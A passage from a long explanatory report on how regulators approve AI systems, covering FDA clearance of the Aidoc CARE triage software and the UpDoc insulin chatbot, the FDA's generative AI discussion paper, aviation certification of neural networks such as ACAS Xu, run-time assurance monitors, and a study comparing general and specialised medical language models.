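| CARE (K252970) | 11 | 280 per finding | 94.0% to 99.3% | 95.7% to 99.3% | 45 seconds |

CARE looks slightly better. All eleven of its specificities, and ten of its eleven sensitivities, are higher than those of both single-finding programs.

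This does not show that breadth helped, because the programs' tests differed. An injured spleen may be easier to see than a torn aorta. The scans came from different sets of patients, and the results depend on which other diseases the negative scans contain. Aidoc chose the eleven conditions and may have left out some that the model handled less well. The confidence intervals are so wide that several of the differences could be due to chance.

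The comparison is also a poor test of foundation models because, according to the CARE record, Aidoc fine-tuned the dissection program from one too. The two products differ in how many findings they report, but perhaps not much in how general their underlying models are. To isolate the effect of breadth, Aidoc could train eleven single-finding programs on the same data as CARE and run them all on the same scans. None of these records describes such an experiment, though researchers have directly compared general and specialised clinical models elsewhere.

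The difference in speed is larger but also hard to interpret. CARE took 45 seconds to send a notification, about four times as long as the dissection program's 10.7 seconds. One table in CARE's record labels the dissection figure "processing time", so the two measurements may not cover exactly the same steps. Running eleven programs one after another at 10.7 seconds each would take about two minutes, and the previous version of the free-gas program alone took more than four minutes. In its summary, Aidoc treats the two times as similar because either saves several minutes compared with the normal queue.

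A program can also be highly accurate on a test set and still produce many false alerts in practice. The dissection program's positive predictive value is 24.7%, so about three in four of its alerts are false. This is because dissections are rare, and the figure implies that they appear in about 2.5% of scans. CARE looks for eleven conditions, each with its own prevalence, so a hospital would need the positive predictive value for each one to know how far to trust a flag.

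### A conversation around a fixed rule

Unlike CARE, a program that talks to patients has no short list of outputs, but its maker can still restrict what the conversation can change. In December, the FDA (2025) cleared one example, UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA classes it as a drug dose calculator.

A clinician first sets the patient's type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing them in or by talking to a conversational agent. A separate part of the software applies the clinician's rule to calculate the next dose. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the product as conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside. "Deterministic"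 means that the same inputs always give the same dose.

This design lets engineers test the dosing rule like conventional software, but the rule still depends on what the agent records. Suppose a plan raises a 20-unit dose by 10% if the average of the last three morning readings is above 130. The patient's readings are 125, 120 and 115, an average of 120, so the dose should stay the same. If the agent mishears "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average becomes about 132 and the rule raises the dose to 22 units. The patient gets the wrong dose from a correct calculation, much as the flight bag in Melbourne calculated too little thrust from incorrect data.

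Several limits reduce the harm from such errors. By default, UpDoc cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The cap and the lock resemble run-time assurance in aviation, where a simple monitor restrains a complex function. However, when a patient reports a symptom by voice or chat, the lock works only if the agent recognises the symptom. For example, a patient who mentions feeling "a bit wobbly" might be describing dangerously low blood sugar.

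The public record contains little evidence about this part of the system. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "not applicable". The company did submit software documentation, studies in which patients and clinicians used the product, and evidence of tests across the expected uses, so the FDA may have seen tests of the conversation. But the summary does not report how often the agent records a wrong reading or misses a symptom, or what happens when a patient asks about something else.

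The predicate, an older insulin calculator named d-Nav, takes its entries by keypad or from a connected glucose meter. Comparing UpDoc's dosing rule with d-Nav's therefore provides no evidence about UpDoc's conversation with patients, the main new source of risk. UpDoc's maker could measure that risk quite easily by having patients with different accents report known readings and counting the errors.

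### Changes approved in advance

Developers often want to retrain learned systems, but they may need a new submission each time unless the FDA has approved the changes in advance. In 2025, for example, Aidoc filed submissions for dissection and free gas, two findings for which it already had cleared programs. The new versions differed from the old mainly in their training and performance.

A predetermined change control plan, like the one for Apple's hearing aid software, avoids this by setting out the changes, tests and pass criteria in advance. The maker needs a new clearance if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. According to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised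 them.

UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change: default values and clinical definitions, the list of insulins, dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data. For example, the company could raise the maximum dose that clinicians can set, or add instructions in Spanish or Mandarin. Every change must pass all of its automated tests, and data imported from another source must exactly match the same data entered by hand. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the company cannot use the plan to let the conversational agent choose doses.

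A requirement to pass every test gives more assurance about the dosing rule than about the conversation. The rule always gives the same answer for the same input, and engineers can test every branch of it. Patients can report the same reading in many ways, and a learned agent might handle one phrasing correctly and another incorrectly. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 independent conversations without an error would not rule out an error rate of 1%. If the agent also began talking to patients in Mandarin, its record in English would be weak evidence of how well it understood them.

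None of the five categories mentions replacing the model behind the agent. A company that rents a model from another firm may not control when that model changes. UpDoc's plan would require the company to assess any change outside the five categories and decide whether the change needs a new submission, but the company could do this only if it knew the model had changed.

Another difficulty with programs that perform several tasks is deciding how much to retest when one task changes. Suppose Aidoc wanted to improve CARE's detection of kidney stones. If each condition has its own module on top of a fixed foundation model, Aidoc could retrain the kidney stone module and repeat only its test of 280 scans. If the conditions share trained parameters, the change might affect all eleven, so Aidoc would have to repeat every test. The record describes CARE as a single "multi-triage module", which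 suggests some sharing, but does not explain how the parts connect. Avionics engineers limit retesting by partitioning software, but a learned system with shared parameters has no equivalent boundary.

### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, deals with products whose inputs and outputs nobody can list. The agency describes the paper as a request for comments, not draft or final guidance. It leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

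According to Digital Health Insights, the paper starts from the problem that methods for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. No manufacturer can test every conversation, just as medical schools and licensing boards do not test doctors on every case. Schools and boards examine a sample of knowledge and skills, supervise new doctors in practice, and keep checking them afterwards. The FDA is considering a similar sequence for devices. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard had proposed one in a medical journal, according to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*. Google develops generative AI models, so it has an interest in the outcome.

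The paper assesses a function's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from providing information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. In the paper's examples, as reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although the program takes no action itself. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting stroke treatment.

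The FDA has long graded software by the severity of harm because it could not estimate how likely a software failure was. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on a law firm's blog, device regulation expert Adrienne Lenz (2026) compares the new scheme, which also considers how independently software acts, to the usual method of multiplying severity by probability. When software acts more independently, people have less chance to catch its mistakes, so a mistake is more likely to cause harm. Independence therefore serves as a rough substitute for part of the missing probability, but it does not measure how often the software makes mistakes.

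Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* explains that a chat may begin with general information and end by directing the patient to do something. The FDA would therefore assess whole, realistic conversations. It would not treat such advice as less directive because "talk to your doctor" was added.

**Competency tests.** The first stage of evaluation, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would test the device without patients. The paper suggests ten areas in four groups, and the maker would use those that fit the device's purpose and risk:

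| Group | Number of areas | What the tests might check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope when users try to manipulate it, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical skill | 4 | Following current guidelines, asking the right questions, calculating doses, explaining things clearly |
| Consistency | 2 | Giving the same answer to a reworded question, working equally well across dialects and levels of literacy |
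| Acting as an agent | 1 | Noticing errors in the tools it uses, getting human approval before irreversible steps |

Excessive caution is also a failure. A device that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would harm patients in other ways.

The graders would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Another language model could grade the answers if it met the same standard. That would make large tests affordable, but two models trained on similar text might share mistakes, as the 27 program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

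**Clinical confirmation.** The second stage would check whether good test results hold up in care. The FDA lists five methods, from the least to the most demanding:

1. Run the device on records of real patients.
2. Run it alongside normal care, but hide its outputs from the people treating the patient.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its outputs on real cases.
5. Study its effects prospectively, perhaps in a randomised trial.

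A maker would not always need the fifth. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA might compare the device with a clinician panel's consensus or a median clinician.

Exams work for doctors partly because a doctor who handles the cases on the exam well usually handles similar cases well. A maker would have to show that this is also true of its device, just as it would have to before using evidence for one function of conventional software to support another.

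### The finished device and the model inside it

The FDA would evaluate the product that patients or clinicians use, as the maker intends to sell it. A high score for the foundation model alone would not be enough, because the maker's instructions to the model, the documents it can search and the limits on its answers all affect what the user sees. Two products built on one model would need separate tests. The FDA similarly distinguishes a medical app from the phone it runs on.

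The device maker may know very little about the model. The paper therefore suggests that model developers could voluntarily send the FDA a confidential master file, which device makers could cite with permission. The file might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. Vendors of off-the-shelf software can already file information this way. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

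The FDA acknowledges that model developers have limited incentive to disclose information about their models, and medical devices are probably a small part of their business. Notice of updates is perhaps the most valuable disclosure, since an unannounced change could invalidate a device maker's tests. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that device makers repeat a performance test every night to catch such changes. This wouldn't require the developer's cooperation, but it would detect only changes that affect the tested cases.

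The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the competency tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of real outputs and watch for declining performance. Sampling would find errors that never lead to an injury report. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange, though it sells services to companies that would benefit from it. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. The first patients would rely on weaker evidence than later ones, as the first passengers do in Rushby's account of aircraft certification.

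### The missing requirements

Lenz mainly objects that the paper discusses how to test a device without explaining how to write its requirements. Under the quality rules, a maker derives its acceptance criteria from written design inputs. The paper accepts that generative devices give varied outputs and may keep changing, but does not explain what their design inputs should look like. Lenz thinks this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing, and regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially new names for verification and validation.

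The objection is strong, but the ten areas partly answer it. "Convert units correctly" is close to a requirement, and so is "never recommend a drug to which the patient has reported an allergy". A requirement for asking the right follow-up questions is much harder to write, because the right questions depend on the patient. A maker can still set a target score of, say, 95% on a set of test conversations. But someone has to decide which mistakes are acceptable in the other 5%, because a missed stroke and a clumsy explanation count equally in a single score.

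The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a related request in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It asked the FDA to evaluate defined clinical tasks under stated conditions instead of a general "competency", a term that might suggest a device has human-like ability. Generative devices would then be evaluated more like CARE, with a result for each task on a list. This approach would make verification easier but would not cover uses beyond the listed tasks.

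The Chamber also wanted clear criteria for placing a device on the two axes, with worked examples, so that different reviewers would place similar products in the same position. It warned that companies might design around sharp boundaries between categories, and it opposed treating every product for patients as riskier than one for professionals. Its preference for flexibility is unsurprising because its members include device makers and model developers, but clear criteria would help reviewers too.

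The FDA had received more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*) by the time the comment period closed on 19 October, and respondents were divided. Groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these devices' safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument matters for the risk scheme, which gives credit for supervision by a clinician, because that supervision provides little protection if the clinician cannot realistically check the output.

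In November, the FDA still planned to develop a policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Rick Abramson, who directs its digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance on generative AI in general and on narrower topics. That could take years. Covington notes that the FDA followed its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices with an action plan in 2021 and issued its main guidance years after that. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

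Congress may act separately. Senator Bill Cassidy released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, and invited comments until 1 December 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that the bill would specify which AI health products the FDA oversees and let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis.

Companies are developing devices with less restricted outputs than CARE's. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Both draft radiology reports for a doctor to check. The status gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development but does not permit it to sell the product. A drafted report can mention any abnormality in the image, or one that isn't there, so the company cannot test the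 device with a fixed set of 280 scans per finding.

### When is a chatbot a medical device?

Because intended use depends mainly on what the maker claims, a product with a narrow function can face stricter FDA rules than a general one. When a person with diabetes asks whether to take more insulin, UpDoc applies a rule set by the patient's own clinician, and its maker needed FDA clearance. A general chatbot may give advice on insulin and on thousands of other medical questions, but its maker may need no clearance if it sells the product for general use and makes no medical claim.

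One reason for this is that people also look up medical questions in books and search engines. Another is that the FDA could not review every subject that a general product might cover. And if a company promoted its chatbot for managing diabetes, the general label would offer it much less protection from regulation.

A patient's risk depends on the software's answer and on how far the patient relies on it, and the maker's claims change neither. In slides on the challenges of generative AI, FDA scientists include the difficulty of defining intended use for products with open-ended inputs and outputs. The discussion paper does not resolve this. Covington points out that it leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. The paper's warning about "talk to your doctor" disclaimers concerns how to grade a device's risk, so it applies only to products that already count as devices.

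Under a separate exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a device if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support still limits this exemption to software for professionals. A chatbot that recommends a treatment to a doctor and shows the evidence might qualify, but one that gives the same recommendation to a patient could not.

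The exemption assumes that professionals will check the software's answers. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), an opinion article, argues that busy doctors may not look through layers of explanation when an answer seems reasonable. The article presents no measurements, but the concern applies equally to the supervised functions in the FDA's new risk scheme.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer says in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The regulation's preamble states that software for general purposes is not a medical device, even when people use it in healthcare. A general chatbot with no medical claim can therefore stay outside the device rules in Europe too, even if people often ask it about their insulin.

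## How is aviation preparing to approve machine learning?

Aviation authorities are preparing to approve trained networks for one stated function at a time, under conditions the applicant declares in advance, and only after training has stopped. The main European and American documents were still drafts or plans in autumn 2026, and the first detailed industry standard will go no higher than Level C. For functions whose failure would be more dangerous, engineers may be able to put a simple conventional monitor around the network, but only if that monitor can measure the danger.

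### Where the chain breaks

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot steers accordingly.

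Engineers can write the top-level requirements as usual, for example that the network must estimate the distance to within a metre. In conventional software, they would then write low-level requirements and use those to write the code. Here, a training program adjusts thousands of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers match the labels on a set of images. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) concludes that this breaks the links between levels, because the designer cannot derive requirements that describe the weights or trace the weights back to higher-level requirements.

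Structural coverage does not help either. The code that runs a simple network is a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds them up and replaces negative totals with zero. Its main decision is whether a total is negative, and a single image will usually produce both outcomes many times. One or two images could therefore achieve full coverage, even at Level A. A network with random weights would probably steer the aircraft off the runway, but it would achieve full coverage just as easily.

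The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for networks that stay fixed in service, since they require only that a system perform its intended function and that its failures be tolerable. But it considers the guidance inadequate for showing that such networks meet these requirements. With NASA, it is exploring an alternative to that guidance based on three "overarching properties". Intent means the written description of the function captures what people need, correctness means the product matches the description, and innocuity means anything else in the product has no unacceptable effect. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In conventional software, engineers can at least find the code that no requirement covers and remove it or switch it off.

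### Declaring where the network will work

EASA (2026) suggests that authorities start with the system's intended function by asking the applicant what task the system supports, where its operational domain ends and what people should not use it for. The applicant then describes the operational design domain, the conditions under which the machine-learning component is meant to work.

For the runway system, an invented and much simplified domain might look like this:

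| Parameter | Declared conditions | Number of bands |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet | 2 |
| Runway width | 30 to 60 metres | 3 |
| Centre line paint | Fresh, worn | 2 |
| Speed | 20 to 70 metres per second | 3 |

These bands make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 108 combinations. The developer can check whether the training and test data include wet runways at night with worn paint, and collect more if they don't. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines the domain by parameters and sorts the data an application might receive in operation into categories. It contrasts this approach with the one used for self-driving cars, where developers usually build the domain from driving scenarios.

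Covering more conditions quickly increases the amount of testing required. By the 3/*n* rule, bounding the failure probability at 1% in every combination of conditions takes about 300 failure-free landings in each, or 32,400 in all. Adding snow as a third surface raises the total to 48,600. Photographs are easier to collect than landings, but a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 600 in 20 seconds on one runway, and those 600 are far from independent.

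*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog essay on EASA's latest concept paper, reports that EASA regards the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is weak because an engineer who finds an image inside the declared domain knows only that the network ought to cope with it, while one who traces a line of code to a requirement knows why the line is there. The list of parameters may also leave out something important. The table above omits tyre marks, for example, and a long black streak beside a worn centre line might mislead the network on a dry runway in daylight. The Ariane 5 developers left a similar gap when they omitted the new rocket's trajectory from the specification.

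### Learning assurance

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that replaces the usual certification evidence below the level where machine learning developers can no longer produce it. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, describes learning assurance as the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software.

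Much of the evidence concerns data. The developer has to show that the images are correctly labelled and represent the declared domain, and that the network performs well on images not used in training. If the developer picks the test images at random, neighbouring frames from the same landing will end up in both the training and test sets, and a network that has only memorised particular runways will score well. Testing on airports left out of the training data entirely would be harder and more useful.

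The trained network then has to run on the aircraft's computer. Engineers might round its weights to save memory, which can change its outputs, so they verify the installed version again. The FAA considers this part entirely traditional, because by then the network is a mathematical function that engineers have to program correctly.

The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It has made learning AI a lower priority because nobody can test every version of a system that changes in flight. A manufacturer can still collect data in service and retrain a network on the ground, but each new version needs its own assurance. The UK's Military Aviation Authority similarly recommends that early applications use models that remain fixed within a defined operational design domain (MAA (2025)).

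Freezing a network ensures that the same image always gets the same answer, but it doesn't make the network predictable. A slightly different image may get a different answer that engineers can't explain. EASA also leaves much of the method to applicants. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them.

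### What the draft rules cover

EASA grades AI systems by the role left to people. At Level 0, software analyses information in the background with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person who makes the decisions, and at Level 2 it can act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from design assurance levels.

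| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Autonomy | Large general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March; responses pending in September | Levels 1 and 2 | Left for later |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August | Adds Level 3 | Language models included, with limits on criticality |
| FAA roadmap | First version, July 2024; not a rule | Defines no levels | Discussed as tools for engineers |
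| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft, due by 31 December | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft; no human factors guidance | No specific provision; supervised learning only |

EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025, partly to align aviation with the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as a generic framework that a second proposal will apply to particular areas of aviation. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the second proposal was still to come.

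The concept paper goes further but is not binding. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts (EASA (2026)). According to mefby, EASA limits the paper to AI built for specific jobs and considers artificial general intelligence impossible to certify at present. The paper would still allow off-the-shelf language models in functions of limited criticality if their performance is carefully evaluated first. A developer could thus use a general model for a narrow function, much as avionics suppliers already do with operating systems.

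EASA also proposes to give credit for accidents a system prevents. Regulators have traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails. Under the proposal, a system that clearly makes flying safer overall could be assigned an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. This could matter a great deal to applicants if it moved a function from Level B to Level C, because ED-324 covers nothing stricter than Level C.

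ED-324 is the most detailed of these efforts and the most cautious. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and that do not adapt in service. An applicant cannot use it if the safety analysis calls for Level A or B. Developers usually finish training large language models with reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December, with a report on reinforcement learning due in June 2027.

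The FAA wants to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects, then move on to those with more serious effects. It settles criteria with each applicant individually and planned to turn the results into papers on particular uses by early 2026. On 28 September its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, though the FAA may already have issued some of the papers. The roadmap lists language models as possible aids for testing software, tracing requirements and reviewing safety reports. The FAA warns that their output can include fabricated material, and it holds the company responsible for the result regardless of how the company produced it.

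### ACAS Xu, a table turned into networks

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers built a mathematical model of encounters, penalized near-collisions heavily and needless turns lightly, and calculated the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each situation. The results filled a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified avionics hardware.

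In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. A later version used 45 small networks. The full system has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it and its relative heading;
- the speeds of the two aircraft;
- the time until they lose vertical separation;
- the previous instruction.

The designers divided the time into nine values and trained a separate network for each combination of time value and instruction. With five possible instructions, that made 45 networks. Each network takes the other five inputs and returns a score for each instruction: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

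*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for proving properties of these networks instead of sampling their answers. Each network has 300 hidden units, and each unit either passes its total on or, if the total is negative, outputs zero. Once the set of units that output zero is fixed, the network is a simple linear formula. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that would violate a stated property and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. If it finds that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, which no number of tests could establish.

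They checked ten properties, including these four:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; four checks ran out of time |
| If it is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network does not choose "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | The check of one network ran out of time |
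| If vertical separation is large and the last instruction was "weak left", the network repeats it or says "clear of conflict" | False for the network checked |

The counterexample in the last row is a good argument for the method, since testers could easily have missed it. The proofs cover less than they seem to. The second property applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in under a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second could hardly help in that time. Proving the property shows that the network behaves sensibly under these conditions, but doesn't show that it prevents collisions.

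Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer moved closer to that goal in 2019 by calculating which positions two aircraft could reach over a series of instructions. ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark for verification tools, which now settle most of the original questions quickly. RTCA's 2020 standard for the system, DO-386, nevertheless uses tables. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues, several of them from Airbus, proposed a hybrid that keeps part of the tables as a safety net for situations where the networks' instructions might differ from the tables'.

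ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case because its networks have only about 13,300 weights each and can be compared with the reference answers in the table. The FAA lists three uses to study: efficiently approximating known equations, recognising features of an image, and perceiving the surroundings. A network that interprets runway camera images has no table of correct answers to be compared with. Its inputs are also harder to specify. An engineer can write "distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet" as a range of inputs, but nobody knows how to write "every image of a wet runway" as a range of pixel values.

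### Has anyone approved a learned function for flight?

As of late 2026, no authority appears to have certified a trained network for a safety-critical function on an airliner. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that AI supports many airline operations but does not yet fly the aeroplane. EASA said in 2023 that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one novel design (EASA).

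How aviation prepares to approve machine learning also depends on what counts as machine learning. The FAA describes the risk models behind ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, as products of machine learning. But an aircraft that uses ACAS X carries fixed tables, which engineers computed from a model of encounters between aircraft and can inspect entry by entry.

Paul and colleagues are trying to find out what Level A approval would require. For their runway system, they divide intent, correctness and innocuity into smaller claims and list the evidence each claim would need. They had previously done this for a Level D function. They call the results promising but say the approach needs more work. Their report is not FAA policy.

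### A simple monitor around a complex function

Run-time assurance avoids some of these difficulties by tolerating errors in the complex function. A simple, verified monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches control to a simple, verified backup before the aircraft reaches a safety limit. UpDoc's cap on changes to insulin doses is a similar safeguard.

The idea draws heavily on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His main aircraft example was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controls used sophisticated new software, while a secondary controller used simpler control laws based on those of the 747. The new software could improve the flight as long as it kept the aircraft in a state the simpler laws could handle.

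At every check, the monitor calculates the worst state the complex function could reach before the backup could take effect. If the backup could keep the aircraft safe from that state, the complex function keeps control. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

The standards body ASTM published the approach as a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The complex function may lack the usual assurance evidence, but the monitor, the switch and the backup must have as much of it as the hazard requires. The US Air Force has used the same principle in its F-16s since 2014, in a system that treats the pilot as the complex function and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

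### Working out the margin

Suppose a learned controller flies a survey drone that must stay at least 150 metres above the ground. The backup levels the drone off with an upward acceleration *a*. If the drone is descending at speed *v* and the backup takes *t* seconds to respond, the drone loses

*v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

metres of height before it stops descending. With *v* = 20 metres per second, *t* = 1.5 seconds and *a* = 4 metres per second squared, that comes to 30 + 50 = 80 metres. If the height reading could be 10 metres too high, the monitor must switch at 150 + 80 + 10 = 240 metres.

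At twice the descent speed, the drone loses 60 + 200 = 260 metres, and the monitor must switch at 420 metres. A fixed alarm height would therefore either be unsafe in a fast descent or cause needless alarms in a slow one.

The calculation also assumes a constant descent speed during the delay, but a faulty controller might push the nose down. If it can accelerate the descent by 2 metres per second squared, the drone is descending at 23 metres per second when the backup responds, and the total height lost rises from 80 metres to about 98. The margin has to cover the worst the controller can do, but the engineer doesn't need to know what would cause it. The same monitor would work for a network, a conventional program or a much more general model.

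The effect on the failure rate can be large. If the controller heads for the ground once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail once in a million such events, the drone breaks the limit once in a billion hours:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Engineers would need about three million failure-free trials to support the second figure by testing, which is conceivable for a few lines of arithmetic in a simulator. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller fails. A shared altimeter would violate this condition, because one wrong reading could both send the drone down and prevent the monitor from detecting the problem.

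### When a monitor cannot help

The FAA asks why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safety. For the drone, a good answer is that a backup that only levels off is safe but can't do the survey. Other functions have no safe backup this simple. An aircraft that has just touched down at 70 metres per second cannot stop and wait for help, so its backup has to steer along the same runway. A collision-avoidance system has the same problem, because giving no instruction leaves both aircraft on course to collide. Damour and colleagues' safety net works because the original tables can supply instructions instead.

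A monitor also needs a measurable limit. A radar altimeter, for example, measures height independently of the learned controller. But if a network fails to detect another aircraft in a camera image, no measured value crosses a limit. The monitor could check that the light and speed are within the declared domain, but this would not show that the network had missed the aircraft.

At airports that have one, an independent radio signal marking the centre line would be a much better check on the runway network than a second vision system that looks for what the first one missed. The second system would be about as complex as the function it checks, and the applicant would have to assure it by the same unfinished methods. Without a check like the radio signal, the network itself has to meet the assurance level required for the hazard, and the first issue of ED-324 will give applicants no way to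 show that it meets Level A or B.

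## Do general models do worse than specialised ones at the same task?

General language models beat specialised medical products in one prominent study and lost to them in two others. None of these studies isolates the effect of breadth, because the specialised products also rely on language models and their makers generally do not say which. On chest X-rays, networks trained for particular findings have mostly done better than broader models. Researchers usually report average accuracy, but a certifier would also want to know how accurate a model is for the group of patients it handles worst and whether it gives the same answer when given the same input twice.

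### Doctors' questions

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, most of them at NYU Langone Health. They tested three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) against two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both products look up medical sources and use them to write an answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation.

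The researchers used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, from a collection called MedQA. They took another 500 from HealthBench, which scores written answers against criteria from physicians. The last 100 were questions that clinicians had put to a GPT model at NYU Langone during their work. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to these from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them, and three of them rated each answer. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article on the German news site heise online, gives the scores:

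| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The researchers also had the clinicians rate Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results. It scored 3.27, about the same as the two clinical products.

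The general models' lead is small on MedQA, where Claude answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The lead is clearer on the real questions, where all twelve clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical products. The clinicians found no significant difference in how often the systems gave harmful advice or made things up. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, and the raters' comments on its weaker answers mostly described missing clinical content, safety-critical omissions or poor organisation.

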